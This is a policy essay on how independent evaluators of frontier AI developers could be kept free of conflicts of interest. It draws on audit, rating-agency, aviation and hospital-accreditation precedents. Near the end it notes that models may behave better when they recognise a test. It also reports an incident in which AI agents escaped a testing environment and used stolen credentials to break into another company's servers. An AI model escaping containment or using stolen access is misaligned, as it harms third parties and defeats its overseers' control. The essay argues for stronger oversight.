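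Staff also move between evaluators and the AI industry. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI models and whose natural customers are AI developers. Neither move was improper, but when an evaluator's staff may soon be selling to developers, their career prospects create a conflict of interest that will not appear in any contract.

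According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories, with privileges like those of employees, and disputes over publishing findings soon followed. An embedded evaluator sees much more than an outsider with a list of documents, but also spends every day with the people whose work they may have to fail.

Owning shares in an AI company is the most direct conflict of interest, and a common one, because AI companies pay their staff partly in equity. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold equity, and that former employees of private companies often can't sell theirs quickly. A blind trust, in which somebody else manages the investments, would not solve this, because it hides the holdings from their owner only if the manager can sell the original shares and buy others.

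### Rules proposed for AI evaluators

The first published standard for evaluators is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. It sets conditions for individual evaluations. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, an evaluator's payment may not depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer. The evaluator must also have enough access, computing power and time, and must control its methods and how it presents the results.

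*Frontier AI Auditing* adds restrictions on people and firms:

- Lead auditors may not own shares directly in the company they audit. Other members of the team may, if they disclose them.
- People who move between auditors and AI companies observe a cooling-off period, in either direction.
- A firm keeps its audits strictly separate from other work, such as consulting.
- No single client provides so much of a firm's revenue that it threatens the firm's independence.
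- A public register lists auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

The revenue rule is hard to apply in AI because few companies build frontier models. Other professions often set the limit for one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator with five equal clients earns 20% from each, and would need at least seven to stay under 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators may need other customers. Any limit should count free credits at their market price, because developers could otherwise replace fees with credits.

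The rule on shares covers only the company under audit, so a lead auditor could own shares in that company's closest rival. Failing the company's model would delay the company and might raise the value of the auditor's shares. Disclosure of indirect conflicts would reveal some of these cases, but with only a handful of leading firms in the industry, it would be simpler to ban lead auditors from owning shares in any frontier developer.

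Kalkar and colleagues are more worried about who controls the evaluation. A company that commissions an evaluation can create a conflict by paying for it, and a company that only invites evaluators in still sets the terms. They would separate funders from evaluators. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) relies more on competition. Government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers, and developers who chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

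| Proposal | Main protection against conflicts | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Disclosure, no payment by result, and the evaluator's control of methods and reporting | Nobody with legal power; the standard is voluntary |
| Brundage and colleagues | Limits on shares, job moves, consulting and dependence on one client | A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board |
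| Kalkar and colleagues | Separation of payment from evaluation; IVOs do not choose which risks matter | A separate body that designates and oversees IVOs |
| Ball | Competition among several private bodies, with safeguards against a race to the bottom | Government, which authorizes and oversees the bodies |

The proposals are compatible in many places, but Ball's makes the strongest assumption, which is that competition will keep evaluators neutral. This holds only if the customers want a strict evaluator, and a developer seeking legal protection may want the most lenient one available. Neutrality would then depend mostly on Ball's safeguards against a race toward leniency. AEF-1 requires the least, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that a standard built largely on disclosure will not be enough when readers can't check the results. Brundage and colleagues propose the most complete set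 of rules for individual auditors, and their oversight body could take away an auditor's accreditation.

Several of these authors have a stake in the rules they propose. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors, including people from METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that evaluate AI, which would gain work if audits became common. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813. All of them state their affiliations, and their proposals are detailed because of their experience. But before California's Government Operations Agency writes its criteria for IVOs, it should get advice on conflicts from people who do not plan to apply.

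### Strict exclusion and the small pool of experts

Excluding everyone with a tie to a developer would be the simplest rule but probably a bad one, for the same reason that a total ban on former insiders would be a mistake for the board. An evaluator with no former insiders on staff could miss a dangerous ability or fail to notice that a company had given it a misleading version of the model.

Barring evaluators from hiring people from industry could also replace one conflict with another. More of their staff would then come from campaign groups and from research institutes that depend on a few foundations. Those people would have no shares to sell, but some would have firm views about whether the developers should exist.

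Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive. Someone who recently left a developer could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, under a different lead auditor. They recognize that the lead auditor might lead in name only while the subcontractor does all the real work. They note evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings, which gives them a reason to understand the work.

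Conflict-of-interest rules should be stricter for roles with more power. Like independent board members, the people who decide whether a model passes and those who sign the report should hold no shares in any frontier developer and should complete a waiting period of at least two years. Specialists could join sooner if the evaluator disclosed their ties, kept them out of the final decision and had someone without those ties repeat any measurement that decided the result. A cap on recent industry staff in each team would prevent it from consisting entirely of such specialists.

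A levy could cover the cost of strict rules for a few senior people. If 20 people each took a year of paid leave before or after a senior post, at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for a good engineer, the total would be $20 million. That is small compared with FINRA's budget of roughly $1.5 billion.

Selling shares can also bring a large tax bill. People who must sell investments to take a federal job can get a certificate that lets them postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved assets, such as diversified funds. Congress could extend this to senior evaluators and independent members of an AI body. Shares in private companies are harder to sell, so Congress could require the developer to buy them back at the price of its latest funding round.

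## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator whose staff own no shares in AI companies can still depend on one of those companies for next year's contract. Under the Accord, California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its own evaluator and usually pays the bill. Critics of this arrangement argue roughly as follows:

1. A company wants a favourable report, and a company that picks its evaluator can pick one likely to give it.
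2. An evaluator that lives on fees knows this, so it earns more by being lenient.
3. The risk of losing its reputation or licence is too small to outweigh those earnings.
4. When evaluators compete, the strict ones lose clients, so they all relax their standards or leave the market.

Companies sometimes want a strict evaluator. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American certifier, to test their electrical products, and shoppers still trust its mark. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, explains that a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so manufacturers gain from a strict test. A hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans might demand an honest evaluation for the same reason. But if a model helps someone attack a power company, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. The argument against letting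 developers hire their own evaluators is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of the proposed AI bodies.

Whether reputation is enough to keep an evaluator honest depends on the sums involved. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year and would normally stay for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, it costs the evaluator $10 million on average. Suppose also that the evaluator's licence is worth $100 million, and that a regulator has a 5% chance of catching a soft report and revoking the licence. A soft report then costs only $5 million on average, so the evaluator makes more money by writing one. If the chance of detection were 20%, a soft report would cost $20 million on average, and the evaluator would make more by reporting honestly.

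A regulator can therefore make the evaluator's income independent of its findings, or check its work more often. An experiment in India did both.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The factory used to hire and pay the auditor.

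The court that ordered this system included safeguards much like those now proposed for AI. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report.

By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the work cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of factory, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

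Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
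- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took each auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the engineers' reading, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings, which measures how widely they vary. They averaged the results into one score for each auditor, with zero meaning no difference on average. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment stayed at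 45,000 rupees.

False reporting was routine under the old rules. The legal limit for soot and dust from a boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

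The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some continued, since 39% of the auditors' soot readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the result cannot be due to the new system attracting firms that were more honest. This is strong evidence that evaluators adjust their findings to suit whoever chooses and pays them.

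About six months after the last audits, the researchers had independent teams measure pollution at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, gives the fall as 28%. A few very dirty plants account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

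Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Honest audits changed factories' behavior only where the factories expected a serious penalty.

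### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four parts separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone probably would not have helped, because an auditor could have kept the extra money and still skipped the measurements.

Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the plants with new rules had been falling during the first year, and it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all these plants at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. The evidence for the repeat visits is weaker and comes from auditors working under the old rules, who became more accurate after engineers had recently checked one of their plants.

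The parts probably depend on each other. If a factory can choose its auditor, it will look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor on a fixed fee can save money by inventing them, and an auditor chosen by lottery can still take a bribe for a good report.

Gujarat adopted much of the system in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, the fee is fixed, and academic auditors recheck the work. But the factories pay the fee, and neither J-PAL nor 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, mentions accuracy bonuses in its account of the reform. The 80% figure comes from the full system, so the version now in force may work less well.

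### From 473 factories to a dozen AI companies

A lottery can work with only a few evaluators. If three qualify, each has a one-in-three chance of being assigned to a given developer, no matter how strict it was last time. But the developers must not control who qualifies, or they could keep a strict evaluator off the list.

Annual lotteries would be wasteful, since an evaluator may need months to learn how a developer trains and protects its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of start-up time. A fixed three-year term, during which the developer could not dismiss the evaluator, would keep most of the lottery's benefit.

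Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. An engineer can remeasure a chimney with the same equipment, but no instrument measures the probability of a catastrophe. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model finds a known type of software flaw, or check that the developer kept the logs it described. A bonus for accuracy makes sense for these checks, but for an overall judgment of risk it would mostly reward evaluators for agreeing with the second team.

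If a regulator rechecks one audit in five at random, an evaluator that does ten audits a year has an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck that year, while an evaluator that does two has a 36% chance. An AI regulator should therefore repeat part of every evaluation instead of repeating one in five in full.

The factories were also small, with less than about $2 million of capital each, and their regulator was willing to punish them. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. A government may hesitate to do something similar to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The experiment is therefore good evidence that different incentives would produce more honest reports on AI, but weaker evidence that the reports would change how AI companies behave.

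### Rating agencies before 2008

A rating agency rates bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. In 1973 the SEC tied the capital that brokers had to hold to the ratings of their bonds, and other regulators later wrote ratings into their own rules. Borrowers therefore needed good ratings to reach many buyers, and they chose which agencies rated them.

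In the 2000s, banks that bundled home loans into securities could ask several credit rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

Comparisons between raters are better evidence of bias than bad forecasts are, because many people with nothing to gain also failed to expect house prices to fall nationwide. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's team for monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than its team for new business. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings of the same companies when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

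Competition between credit rating agencies made their ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Baghai and Becker later found that Standard & Poor's lost business after it withdrew some ratings, then won it back by rating more generously than its rivals.

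In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment, which would have stopped banks from choosing the agency that first rated their new structured securities. A new self-regulatory organization, overseen by the SEC and with an investor majority on its board, would have assigned that agency. Banks could still have paid for additional ratings.

The final law told the SEC to study the idea and adopt it unless it found something better. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never set up the system. Opponents had warned that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might take an assigned rating for a government endorsement. These are reasonable objections to a lottery without rechecks. The Gujarat experiment addressed them by measuring the auditors' accuracy, and a regulator can do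 the same for bond ratings by comparing them with later defaults.

### The Public Oversight Board

The accountants' professional institute set up the Public Oversight Board in 1977 to oversee a programme in which audit firms reviewed each other's work. Most of the board's members came from outside the profession, but the audit firms' dues paid for it.

In January 2000, an inquiry ordered by the SEC found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, many by partners who owned shares in companies the firm audited. The SEC asked the Board to review other large firms for the same problem. In May, the institute's section for firms that audit listed companies told the Board it would not pay for those reviews.

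The firms limited the Board's oversight by refusing to pay for one inquiry, without having to dismiss anyone or win a vote. The charter was rewritten in 2001 to strengthen the Board. But in January 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, the SEC's chairman announced plans for a new body without consulting the Board, and the Board voted to dissolve.

Congress protected the Public Oversight Board's replacement, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, from audit firms withholding money over an investigation they dislike. Listed companies must pay a fee in proportion to their market value, and an auditor may not give a company a clean opinion while the company's fee is overdue. The Public Oversight Board is only one case, but an AI body paid by a dozen companies could easily face the same threat to its funding.

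### Boeing staff who worked for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers do some of its certification work. It used to appoint individual engineers, whom the manufacturer paid but who reported directly to the FAA. Under a later programme, the FAA authorizes a unit inside the company, and the company selects and manages the unit's staff.

Boeing's unit did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

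A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator test and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

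The FAA could have caught more of this. In 2015 government auditors found that one FAA inspector, who oversaw nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work for the agency, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. In 2012 investigators had confirmed that FAA managers overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing to account. Under the older programme, manufacturers had also kept some poorly performing engineers in their posts over the FAA's objections.

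Boeing paid its representatives under both programmes, so pay alone does not explain the failure. The later programme also gave Boeing control over their selection, management and careers. Congress partly reversed this in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each member of these units and banning the company from interfering with their work. The Accord's internal safety teams will be in a similar position to Boeing's unit, but will have no agency to report to.

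### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, defend a system in which developers do choose and pay their regulators, building on a proposal they first released in December 2019. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark respond to the leniency argument by saying that a licence would set the quality of the work, so private regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency.

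One proposal addresses the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A government expert group would license firms that attack models to find their weaknesses. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that its methods justify "high confidence" that a model would not significantly help someone make such a weapon. Every frontier developer would have to hire a licensed firm by a set date. The expert group would keep re-examining the firms and could suspend or revoke their licences.

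As further safeguards, Hadfield and Clark suggest that government could cap each regulator's market share and make it easy for developers to switch regulators. They expect that regulators would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat, and that an agency could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. They treat the rating agencies and Boeing as warnings about weak government oversight, and they accept that the agency would need its own technical experts and a solid budget.

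The system suits self-driving cars better than frontier AI, because a government can count crashes and see which regulator's clients have too many. Waiting to count AI-assisted biological attacks would mean acting too late, so the licence would depend on the expert group's opinion of each regulator's methods. If the group cannot easily tell a good test from a mediocre one, regulators will compete on leniency instead of cost. Easy switching then makes this worse, because a developer can leave a strict regulator as easily as an expensive one.

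The small number of developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. With a dozen companies, the agency would be supervising nearly as many regulators as companies. Fathom, the group behind SB 813, has reached a similar view. It wants compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, and concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market fits voluntary verification better.

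Weil objects that a government able to tell good verifiers from bad ones could do the verification itself. This objection is overstated, because the government can check verifiers by repeating a sample of their work, which takes fewer people than doing all of it. But those people need the same skills as the verifiers, so delegation reduces the government's need for experts without removing it.

Some states are trying the idea anyway. According to Weil, a Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

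### Making insurers the evaluators

Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring every frontier developer to buy liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer, or hire specialists to do it, and set the premium. It would lose money on claims if it was too lenient and lose the client if it was too strict. It could also make cover conditional on fixing a safety problem. The government would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

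There are good precedents for insurers funding evaluators. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned, and car insurers fund crash-safety ratings today. Insurance can also protect outsiders, according to a LawAI post. A homeowner has little reason to pay for the protection that a fire-resistant house gives the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street does.

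An insurer would have little reason to look hard for risks of damage far above the amount it covers. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer has $5 billion of cover. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is $5 million, or 0.5% of that.

Weil accepts this and calls for other measures against extreme risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Developers could share the cost of a catastrophe at any one of them, as nuclear operators do, and courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Weil argues that precautions against insurable harm, such as protecting models from theft, also reduce the extreme risks.

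Having money at stake does not guarantee good judgment either. Before 2008, a unit of the insurance group AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities that the rating agencies had graded highly. The unit badly underestimated the risk, and the US government committed about $182 billion to rescue the group.

Insurers may not want to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way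 to verify customers' security.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any loss records, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers could charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which would reward openness. This may be enough for ordinary harms, but for the largest ones insurers would need reliable evaluations before they could set a price, as a Fortune article (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act points out. Insurance can therefore usefully supplement independent evaluation but is a poor replacement for it.

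Insurers have also begun to fund advocacy for audits. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, has founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), its backers include the AI Underwriting Company, Fathom, and current and former employees of frontier developers.

### The Accord's auditors

Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO* in November that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well, and still keep its promise.

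Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, as the article discloses. The criticism is right, but the proposed remedies (qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties, clear methods and independent quality review) would all let the company keep choosing and paying its auditor. Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates and had to follow a rotation rule, but they still reported illegal pollution as legal. Of the proposed remedies, only quality review resembles what changed their behaviour, and only if the reviewers repeat the tests themselves.

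Desai also praises a joint product that combines the accountants' institute's standard security examination with an AI certificate from AIUC, a private company. The institute's members refused to pay for the Public Oversight Board's reviews in 2000.

### Five remedies compared

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Best evidence | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lottery among approved evaluators | Far fewer false reports in Gujarat, along with fixed pay and rechecks | Few evaluators qualify, and somebody must control the list |
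| Levy with a fixed formula | Whoever runs the fund | The accounting board's fee, which audit firms cannot withhold | Secures the money but does not settle who chooses |
| Rotation | Usually the company | Weak; Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | Wastes knowledge of the developer, and few replacements exist |
| Government purchase | A government agency | Mixed; English councils have had independent auditors but late audits | Political pressure and annual budgets |
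| Insurers | The insurer, which the company chooses | UL's early history and car-safety ratings | Little reason to look for harms larger than the cover |

Rotation is the weakest remedy by itself, because the company still picks the next evaluator and can look for a lenient one.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a levy on AI companies. Each would put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select, pay and rotate the assessors. A company would pay about $10 million on spending of $19 billion, and $50 million on $100 billion. The plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, so contributors could stop paying when they disliked a report, as the audit firms did in 2000. A statute requiring them to pay would prevent this. It should also define which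 spending counts, or companies would argue about which data centres to include.

In England, a single company, Public Sector Audit Appointments, chooses auditors and sets their fees for nearly all local councils. A government-commissioned review found in 2020 that the fees were at least 25% too low, and by September 2023 more than 900 audits were overdue. Complicated accounting rules and a shortage of auditors also contributed to the delays, but an AI body that assigned evaluators and set their fees too low would probably get late or superficial work too.

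Having the government buy evaluations would suit tests that need classified information, such as those on biological weapons, but for other tests it would make evaluators depend on the administration. A better system would combine a levy fixed by statute, a lottery among licensed evaluators for three-year terms, and a second team that repeats part of every evaluation. Congress would have to amend the FRONTIER Act to include the lottery, because the bill has each developer hire its own IVO. Without an amendment, the Under Secretary could probably set minimum fees and stop developers from dismissing an IVO mid-term, because the bill already calls for rules on conflicts of interest and funding.

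## Audit rights over the companies and over the body itself

Even an evaluator with secure funding and no fear of dismissal can report only on what it can see, and the public can trust it only if somebody can examine its work. An *inspection right* lets an oversight body examine the companies it oversees, while a *right of public audit* lets the government, or anyone else, examine the oversight body. Either right can exist formally but achieve very little.

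### Audits of music royalties

The Music Modernization Act allows audits in both directions. The MLC may audit a streaming service once every three years to check that it has paid what it owes. If the service has underpaid by 10% or more, it also pays for the audit. Publishers and songwriters may audit the MLC once a year to check the payments they received.

These audits do not protect owners whom the MLC has not found, because an owner can check only their own payments. Every five years the MLC must also hire an auditor to examine its operations, including how it handles unclaimed royalties, and publish the report. This audit covers the missing owners better, but the MLC chooses the auditor.

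An audit that uncovers a debt is of little use if nobody can collect it. SoundExchange, which has the right to audit the services that pay it, sued the satellite broadcaster Sirius XM in August 2023 for more than $150 million in allegedly underpaid royalties. Two years later a federal judge in New York dismissed the case because the Copyright Act gave SoundExchange no right to sue. SoundExchange's 2022 judgment of about $9.8 million against the streaming service Slacker did not test whether it could sue, because Slacker had consented to the judgment. Record companies can still sue over their own recordings, but a session singer owed $300 has no realistic way to collect it.

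The MLC is in a stronger position because the law requires it to take legal action to enforce services' obligations. It sued Spotify in May 2024 for reclassifying its subscriptions in a way that reduced royalties. A judge dismissed the first complaint but later let the MLC amend it. The law for an AI body should likewise specify who can go to court over an audit finding. If the law gives that job to the supervisor, it should set a deadline for the supervisor to act or explain why it will not.

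### Stanford and Madoff

FINRA has about as much power to inspect its members as a private body can have. Firms must hand over records and make employees testify on request, and a firm that refuses can lose its membership. Even with these powers in place, two very large frauds took place at member firms.

Allen Stanford used his Houston brokerage to sell about $7 billion of certificates of deposit issued by a bank he owned in Antigua. Bernard Madoff ran an investment business inside a respected trading firm and invented its trades. After both schemes collapsed, FINRA appointed a special committee to find out what its examiners had missed. The committee reported in autumn 2009.

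It found that the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, received credible warnings about Stanford's certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. One came through the NASD's own arbitration service, where a former Stanford broker said the firm was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Examiners looked into the certificates, but Stanford argued they were not securities, and doubts about jurisdiction stalled the inquiry. The firm paid a small fine over its sales material and kept selling the certificates until 2009.

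FINRA had a better excuse in Madoff's case, because it has no authority to enforce the law on investment advisers. The committee still found several facts that, with hindsight, examiners should have followed up.

The SEC had more power over both men and did no better. Its staff had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. Its inspector general counted six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years. In 2006, SEC staff asked Madoff for his account number at the clearing house that should have held his clients' shares. He said that he had expected to be caught, but nobody checked the account.

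Most of these failures came after somebody had warned of the problem, so more access would not have helped much. An AI body should have to log each credible warning, decide within a fixed time whether to investigate, and record its reasons. Its supervisor should read the log, including the warnings that the body dismissed. Evaluators should also confirm important claims with someone other than the developer. For example, a cloud provider can confirm how much computing power a developer used.

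### How Medicare checks the hospital inspectors

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, checks the quality of the Joint Commission's hospital inspections through *validation surveys*. State inspectors examine a sample of accredited hospitals from scratch, usually within 60 days of the Commission's visit, and Medicare compares the results.

In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission that state inspectors had examined from 2000 to 2002. The inspectors found serious deficiencies, meaning violations of Medicare's basic conditions, at 157 of them. The Joint Commission had not found serious deficiencies at 123 of those 157, or 78%.

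Some of this gap may have innocent explanations, since conditions can change in a few weeks and two competent inspectors can disagree. Most of the deficiencies concerned the physical environment, which includes fire safety, and the state inspectors found violations of only about 2% of the conditions they checked. But it is hard to explain the gap at 123 hospitals this way, because many building defects take longer than two months to develop.

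Medicare's own measure, the *disparity rate*, made the Joint Commission look better. It divides the number of hospitals where the accreditor missed a serious problem by the number of all hospitals in the sample. For the GAO's 500 hospitals, this gives 123 out of 500, or about 25%. The rate depends partly on how good the hospitals are. If only ten of the 500 had serious problems and the accreditor missed all ten, the disparity rate would be 2%. The share of serious problems that an accreditor misses is a better test of its inspections. Even by Medicare's measure, results did not improve, and by the middle of the 2010s the disparity rate for hospitals was roughly 40%.

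Medicare could do little with the results in 2004 because Congress had written the Joint Commission's status into the 1965 law that created Medicare, and the agency could not restrict or withdraw it. Congress removed this special status in 2008, and the Joint Commission has since had to apply for approval like its rivals.

Research on patients gives only weak evidence that private accreditation makes hospitals safer. Lam and colleagues (2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that relied on state inspections. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to an accredited hospital, compared with 10.6% at the others, a difference the researchers did not count as statistically significant. Death rates after surgery were the same. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer medical readmissions, but their patients rated them slightly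 lower. Hospitals choose their own inspectors, so even these small differences may reflect the kinds of hospitals that seek accreditation.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied patient deaths around the Joint Commission's unannounced hospital inspections. Patients admitted in the week of an inspection were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the weeks before and after (7.03% against 7.21%). Hospital staff apparently take more care when inspectors are present, so a short visit can give too favourable a picture of a hospital's normal work.

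The Joint Commission also has an affiliate that sells advice to hospitals, including on how to prepare for accreditation. The two organizations keep their staff and information separate. Medicare already required accreditors to have policies on conflicts of interest, and in February 2024 it proposed barring them from selling consulting to a facility in the 12 months before its next inspection or in response to a complaint about it. The same rule would be a sensible minimum for AI evaluators, but a complete ban would be simpler. An evaluator should not judge safeguards it designed for a developer, even if it designed them 13 months earlier.

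### What outsiders can learn about a private regulator

The SEC inspects FINRA, but for years it looked mainly at how FINRA examined and disciplined brokers. A 2012 GAO review found that the SEC had done little or no work on other subjects, including FINRA's governance and executive pay. A private board is most likely to serve itself in those areas. The SEC later set up a group dedicated to overseeing FINRA. After the financial crisis, Congress had ordered the GAO to conduct a review every three years, so the auditors did not need an invitation from the SEC or FINRA.

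Journalists and citizens have much weaker rights. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it generally does not cover private bodies, even those with public duties. In 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act did not cover a doctors' organization that reviewed care for Medicare. People can request copies that the supervising agency holds, but the Act has broad exemptions for trade secrets, confidential business information and reports on the supervision of financial institutions. In 2019 the Supreme Court widened the business exemption by dropping the requirement that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

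The law sometimes forbids the supervisor to publish inspection reports. In 2017 Medicare proposed making accreditors publish their reports on hospitals. It withdrew the plan within months because the Social Security Act bars the agency from releasing most of these reports except in connection with enforcement.

Congress can extend disclosure requirements to a private body, as it did for Amtrak, the national passenger railway. An AI body would need an exemption for its test questions, security findings and trade secrets, but mostly not for its budget, contracts, pay, board minutes and votes.

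### What an AI evaluator has to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better.

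In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information for a task. According to Apollo Research, tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI brought in two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) said that OpenAI might have limited this independent audit and that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. Neither letter proves that OpenAI hid anything, and publishing raw logs of a successful break-in could help attackers. But an evaluator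 with a legal right to the complete logs could have settled the question without publishing them.

Evaluators need at least five kinds of access:

| What the evaluator sees | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Models before release, including versions without safeguards | What a model could do if its safeguards failed |
| Models that the company uses only internally | Risks that begin before release or never reach customers |
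| Training records and accounts of computing power | Training runs the company did not mention, and whether training rewarded bad behaviour |
| Incident logs | Whether the company's account of a failure is complete |
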